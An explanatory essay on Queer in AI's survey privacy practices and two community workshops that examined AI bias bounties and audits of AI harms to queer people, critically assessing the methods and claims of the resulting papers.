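Removing names from a dataset is often not enough to protect the people in it. Ashwin and colleagues cite an estimate by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that postcode, gender and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population. But without any data, researchers can't tell whether a medical or hiring system fails queer people.

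Queer in AI tries to resolve this through consent, self-description and limits on how it uses people's information. People can skip questions in its community survey, answer anonymously, describe themselves in their own words and ask the organisers to delete their information. The organisers use the answers to plan programmes and argue for better treatment, and only a handful of them can see individual responses. Face-reading software, by contrast, labels people by guesswork and without their consent, and anyone can use it for their own purposes.

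Queer in AI says it hides exact numbers for categories of three or fewer people, but published percentages can unintentionally reveal them. Ovalle and colleagues report that 3.9% of respondents in countries unsafe for queer people had experienced vandalism or graffiti. All the percentages for those respondents fit a total of 51 people, so 3.9% must mean two. This doesn't identify anyone by itself.

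Queer in AI urged the National Science Foundation (NSF) to count queer scientists and offered to help protect their privacy. According to the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Senators Baldwin Feinstein Call on National Science Foundation to Better Assess LGBTQI*, 1,700 scientists also signed a letter asking for questions that would do this, and oSTEM had pressed for them for years. At that point the NSF had tested questions on both sexual orientation and gender identity but planned to ask only about gender identity.

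The NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, later considered separate questions on each for its survey of new PhDs. It suggested detailed options, space to write in an answer, and a promise not to share individual answers with universities. These safeguards are similar to Queer in AI's own. NCSES added both questions to the 2025 survey, then asked in March 2025 to remove them.

NCSES's *Public comments and response to the Second Federal Register Notice* (2025) attributed the removal to President Trump's executive orders and the centre's own "programmatic needs". A member of the public objected that no order banned questions about orientation and that other agencies still asked them. But other agencies soon dropped such questions too, if they hadn't already. The Williams Institute's *Federal SOGI Data Collection* (2026) counted about 360 federal data collections that had dropped at least one question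 on orientation or gender identity, including at least 60 that had dropped questions on orientation.

Asking for consent and letting people describe themselves can make a survey fairer to respondents, but neither prevents a later government from using the answers differently or dropping the questions. With fewer official figures, researchers will have to rely more on surveys like Queer in AI's, even though their samples are self-selected.

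## Two workshops in which queer researchers examined AI systems

Queer in AI argues that the people an AI system affects should help test it. It has tried this at two workshops, at FAccT in June 2022 and at EurIPS in December 2025. The FAccT workshop was about bias bounties, contests for finding bias, and grew out of a bounty Twitter had held the year before.

### Twitter's bias bounty

In a bias bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for biased behaviour in an AI system and report it. Judges score the reports, and the best win money. The idea comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay hackers for finding security flaws. In July 2021, Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias.

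The contest examined the software that cropped photos on Twitter. Its developers had trained it on records of people's eye movements to predict where a viewer would look first. In September 2020, a PhD student complained that it favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Twitter's researchers then found that it tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). The company had partly stopped using the software by the time of the contest. The winning entry showed that it favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Another showed that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs.

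Scoring was the hardest part because people disagree about what counts as harm and how bad it is, whereas a hacker has either broken into a system or not. Twitter's rubric included the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users it affected, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, objected that counting users would discourage people from looking for harms to transgender people, who are a small part of the population.

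Suppose, as a simplified example, that judges scored a harm by multiplying its severity, from 1 to 10, by the number of people it affected. A fault that slightly annoyed a million users, with a severity of 1, would score 1,000,000, while a fault that outed 10,000 transgender users would score at most 100,000, even at maximum severity. Twitter's actual rubric was less crude and gave extra points for harms to more than one marginalised community.

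Some of the FAccT workshop's organisers had taken part in Twitter's bounty and were disappointed that the rubric missed common harms to queer people. Two of the organisers, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, had helped to run the bounty. In its call for participants, Queer in AI (2022) said that the workshop's results would "ground future algorithmic bias bounty competitions". The organisers therefore began by looking for a better rubric but ended up arguing that companies shouldn't own bounties at all.

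### What nine teams wrote

*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler et al., 2023), a paper by QueerInAI organizers, describes two three-hour workshops, one in person and one online. Nine teams of about three to five people took part. Each team had an organizer as facilitator and a participant who kept a record. The schedule allowed two hours for group work, after talks by staff from Twitter and the Algorithmic Justice League.

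Teams worked in one of two tracks. In the "top-down" track, they revised an existing list of AI harms so that judges could use it to score bounty reports fairly. In the "bottom-up" track, they chose an AI system, listed the harms it might do to queer people, and built their own way of classifying them. The organisers also invited the bottom-up teams to rethink the format of bounties. All six in-person teams worked bottom-up, and all three online teams worked top-down.

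To analyse the results, the researchers collected everything that participants had agreed to share. Each researcher independently labelled the ideas in this material, and the group then sorted the labels into themes. Different subsets of the group repeated the sorting until everyone agreed. The researchers then counted how many teams had discussed each theme.

| Theme | Teams (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms misrepresenting queer people | 7 |
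| Risks of taking part | 6 |
| Data collection that excludes queer people | 5 |
| Censorship | 4 |
| Majority norms built into systems | 4 |
| Missing social context | 3 |
| Whether bounties are effective | 3 |
| Whether people without technical skills can take part | 3 |
| Ownership, incentives and responsibilities | 2 |
| How to run a bounty | 2 |
| Unfair allocation of resources | 2 |

The complaints about misrepresentation mostly matched Ovalle and colleagues' objections to discrete and fixed categories. One team pointed out that some queer people find it affirming to attach their identity to a recognised category, while others find gender categories oppressive in themselves. A clothing site could stop asking about gender or let customers describe it in their own words, and either choice would suit some people better than others.

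Participants noticed that hate groups and queer users both get past moderation software by deliberately misspelling words. The software often misses misspelled slurs, and queer users avoid censorship by writing "seggs" for "sex" or "le$bian" for "lesbian".

The discussion of the risks to participants is probably the most useful part for anyone planning a bounty. A person who reports that an app outed them may out themselves again in the report. Looking for bias also means reading a lot of hateful material about people like oneself. The teams wanted warnings, anonymous reporting and guidance on staying safe online. One team suggested asking parents for consent when young people take part, but this could out a teenager to their parents, which is the kind of harm the team was trying to prevent.

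### Who should own a bounty

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. They argue that companies have little reason to look hard for harms to queer people, because audits cost money, the findings can create legal risks, and queer users are too few to matter much to revenue. A company that runs its own bounty also decides what counts as a harm. It usually asks the public only after release, when it is unlikely to accept that it should never have built the system.

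A community-owned bounty would still be a public contest with prizes, but the community would write the rubric and decide whether a bounty made sense for a particular system.

The workshop supports this conclusion somewhat less than the paper suggests. The paper reports that "many participants" questioned who owns bounties, and in a plain-language summary, Dennler and Queer in AI (2023) write that attendees stressed "the importance of community ownership". Five of the nine teams raised concerns about who controls bounties or the AI systems they cover. But only three teams discussed ownership or how to run a bounty, and those were the teams that stressed that communities should lead instead of companies. The other six might have agreed if asked directly, but the paper doesn't report that anyone asked them.

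Dennler and colleagues also say that all the teams reached similar critiques whichever track they took, and they use this to justify analysing the tracks together. But the quotations they attribute to teams differ in subject by track. Those on ownership, how to run a bounty and the limits of bounties all come from the three online teams, while those on majority norms, social context and the allocation of resources all come from the in-person teams. One would expect this difference from the tasks, since the online teams started from the scoring of bounties and the in-person teams started from an AI system. The online format might also have made a difference. The two explanations can't be separated, because all the online teams worked top-down and all the in-person teams worked bottom-up.

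The case for community ownership, which doesn't depend on a vote, is strongest for the rubric. Twitter's rubric shows how a criterion that looks reasonable can give small groups lower priority. But the claim that company-run bounties cannot be effective is too strong. Participants in Twitter's bounty found biases that the company's own researchers had not reported, such as one against people in wheelchairs.

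Company control probably matters more after people submit their reports. The Algorithmic Justice League studied bug bounties in cybersecurity and found that companies typically have a right to keep the reports secret. It also warned that a company needs staff and procedures to act on what people find.

A community that ran its own bounty could publish everything it found, but it couldn't repair the system. Some participants wanted communities to be able to veto AI systems entirely, which would require a law or a contract, not just a bounty. Dennler and colleagues admit that funding would also be a problem, as would access to systems whose owners don't want them tested. They suggest treating the work as mutual aid, where people contribute because it helps their own community. But 70% of Queer in AI's organisers already reported a lack of time, so this may not be a dependable way to staff an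 audit that takes months.

### Auditing with a worksheet

*Queering the Audits*, by Pranav and colleagues (2026), who are organizers of QueerInAI, describes a 90-minute session at the EurIPS workshop in which 16 queer attendees analysed AI systems in four groups. Each group had 30 minutes to analyse a system and ten more to summarize its findings, before everyone compared results. The paper first appeared in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop of Identity Aware AI* (May 2026), which two of its authors, A Pranav and Anne Lauscher, helped to edit.

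Each group used a worksheet that sorts harms into four kinds, known as the 4Cs:

- **Content** is what a system produces, labels, removes or promotes.
- **Conduct** is the behaviour it encourages or makes possible.
- **Contact** is the connections between people that it creates or breaks.
- **Contract** is the terms on which people use it or work on it.

Livingstone and Stoilova (2021) devised the scheme in *The 4Cs* to classify online risks to children. In the original version, reproduced by Better Internet for Kids (2025), the child is the recipient of content, a participant in contact, an actor in conduct and a consumer under a contract. Pranav and colleagues chose it because people can apply it without knowing how a model works. They also point out that children and queer people have often had little say over their own lives, and that some people are both. One of the authors worked at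 the 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity (Identity-Aware AI, 2026), which may have helped suggest the idea.

The worksheet also divides the making of an AI system into five stages, with questions for each.

| Stage | What participants asked |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | Who decided that this needed solving, and for whom? |
| Data collection | Whose data is missing, and did people really consent? |
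| Model development | What does the system assume, and how does it treat unusual cases? |
| Deployment | Who can use it, and what can people do if it harms them? |
| Evaluation | Who checks it, by what measures, and do affected people take part? |

One group examined an imagined mental health chatbot for queer young people, trained on conversations between therapists and patients. Under *content*, participants worried that the chatbot might learn to treat a client's queerness as the thing to cure, because therapists are not a diverse profession and psychiatry long treated homosexuality as an illness. Being treated this way drove many queer people away from therapy.

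Under *conduct*, they objected to releasing an untested system to people in crisis. Someone in distress may trust a chatbot that sounds caring and follow advice they would otherwise reject. Pranav and colleagues cite an evaluation of 29 mental health chatbots in which none responded adequately to suicide risk.

The *contact* problem was that a chatbot might replace a therapist. Good therapists sometimes challenge what a client believes, but developers often train chatbots to please their users, so a chatbot might agree with a lonely teenager who needed to be challenged. Participants also said that for someone with no affirming therapist nearby, or for whom seeing one would be dangerous, the benefit of having the chatbot might outweigh its harms. The worksheet covered only harms, so the group seems to have raised this benefit without prompting. This is a good example of what people with relevant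 experience can add, because an auditor who counted only harms might recommend withdrawing the chatbot from the people with the fewest alternatives.

Under *contract*, participants criticised privacy terms that young people can't be expected to understand. Pranav and colleagues cite a study that rated 74% of mental health apps as critical privacy risks. Chatbots often fall outside US health privacy law, which leaves users with little recourse.

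The remaining groups dealt with more familiar problems:

- A free chatbot sold advertising based on what users told it, and participants feared that it would show casino offers to people with gambling problems or promote conversion therapy to queer users.
- An image moderation system removed too many pictures of queer people. Participants blamed whoever had defined "sexually explicit", and wanted a way to report wrong decisions and get a prompt answer.
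- Workers labelled hateful posts for low pay. Queer workers in countries that criminalise them could not explain their distress or organise without putting themselves at risk, and participants also wanted labels with more options than "harmful" and "not harmful".

### Where the harms begin

Pranav and colleagues' main finding is that participants traced harms in all four cases to the first two stages, problem definition and data collection. If the participants are right, an auditor who looks only at a finished system's outputs will miss the causes. Their conclusion is plausible, and other researchers have reached similar ones by technical analysis, but the workshop adds little evidence for it because the materials pointed participants towards that answer.

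The worksheet listed the five stages, and participants were asked to identify those at which harms could enter. Almost any harm can be traced in some sense to problem definition, since every system begins with a decision to build it. The scenarios were also leading, and a group would have found it quite hard not to mention an early stage after reading them. The one about labelling hateful posts had the heading "Data collection" and described the work as exposing people to psychological harm for low pay. In the moderation scenario, the system disproportionately targeted queer creators. The chatbot scenario named the training data, and the advertising scenario described the business model.

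Pranav and colleagues give no count of harms by stage, so readers can't see how strongly they clustered. They paraphrase the participants' points throughout and cite published studies alongside them, which is where the 74% and the 29 chatbots come from. It is often unclear how much a group worked out in half an hour and how much the authors added in the write-up.

Because the systems were imagined, participants had no training data to inspect and no developers to question, so they could say where a harm would probably begin but couldn't check. The paper describes four groups of four, but its appendix says that people filled in the worksheet in groups of two to three. The groups may have split up for the written part, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

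The authors acknowledge that the worksheet may have produced the agreement between groups. They also say they can't show that a community audit finds harms a technical one would miss, because they ran no ordinary technical audit of the same systems. They present the workshop as a proof of concept.

That is a fair description of what they did. People with no training in auditing filled in the worksheet and produced sensible concerns in 30 minutes. But elsewhere the paper describes the workshop as providing "empirical grounding" for auditing problem definitions, and calls for rules requiring ethical review before production. Those proposals may well be good, but they have to rest on the earlier research.

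### From one workshop to the next

Pranav and colleagues say that they built on the method of the 2022 workshop, but they changed most of it.

| | FAccT, 2022 | EurIPS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 27 to 45, in nine teams | 16, in four groups |
| Group work | Two hours planned | 40 minutes |
| Task | Rethink how bounties judge harm | Find harms in an imagined system |
| Classification of harms | Teams revised or built one | Organisers supplied one |
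| Results | Counts and quotations | Paraphrase without counts |

A fixed worksheet is quicker and makes groups easier to compare, but it lacks some of what the FAccT participants asked for. They complained that in bounties somebody else had decided in advance what counted as a harm, and an online team warned against fixing today's ideas about LGBTQ harms "in stone". The EurIPS organisers were queer themselves, and the 4Cs are broad enough to cover most harms. But participants who start from a blank page are more likely to come up with a harm the organisers haven't thought of.

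Many of the same concerns came up in both workshops, including censorship, the exposure of private information, and companies whose interests conflict with their users'. Participants in both also wanted a say before anyone builds a system. The two papers have no individually named author in common, which makes the agreement a bit more impressive. Still, Queer in AI organised both workshops, and both drew on people at AI conferences who already knew the literature on these harms.

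Few, if any, participants in either workshop lacked technical training. The EurIPS participants all had a background in AI, and the FAccT participants were all registered for the conference. Dennler and colleagues did not record how many of their participants were queer, and Pranav and colleagues collected no demographic information. A queer teenager who uses a chatbot every night, or someone who labels hateful posts for a living, might well have different priorities.

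Neither workshop audited a real product. The FAccT organisers offered real systems as examples, including the image generator DALL-E, and teams mentioned known incidents such as Grindr sharing users' HIV status with other companies. But nobody tested a system thoroughly and took the results to its developer.

This may partly explain why there is no public sign that a company or regulator has used either workshop's results. Bounties have become somewhat more independent of companies. The public-sector innovation observatory OECD OPSI hosts a profile of Bias Buccaneers, an outside group whose first contest involved Microsoft and Twitter. Humane Intelligence later announced a series of ten bounties, open to all skill levels and supported by Google's charitable arm. Outsiders ran these contests but still relied on technology companies for support, and neither series belonged to a community in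 the sense that Dennler and colleagues meant.
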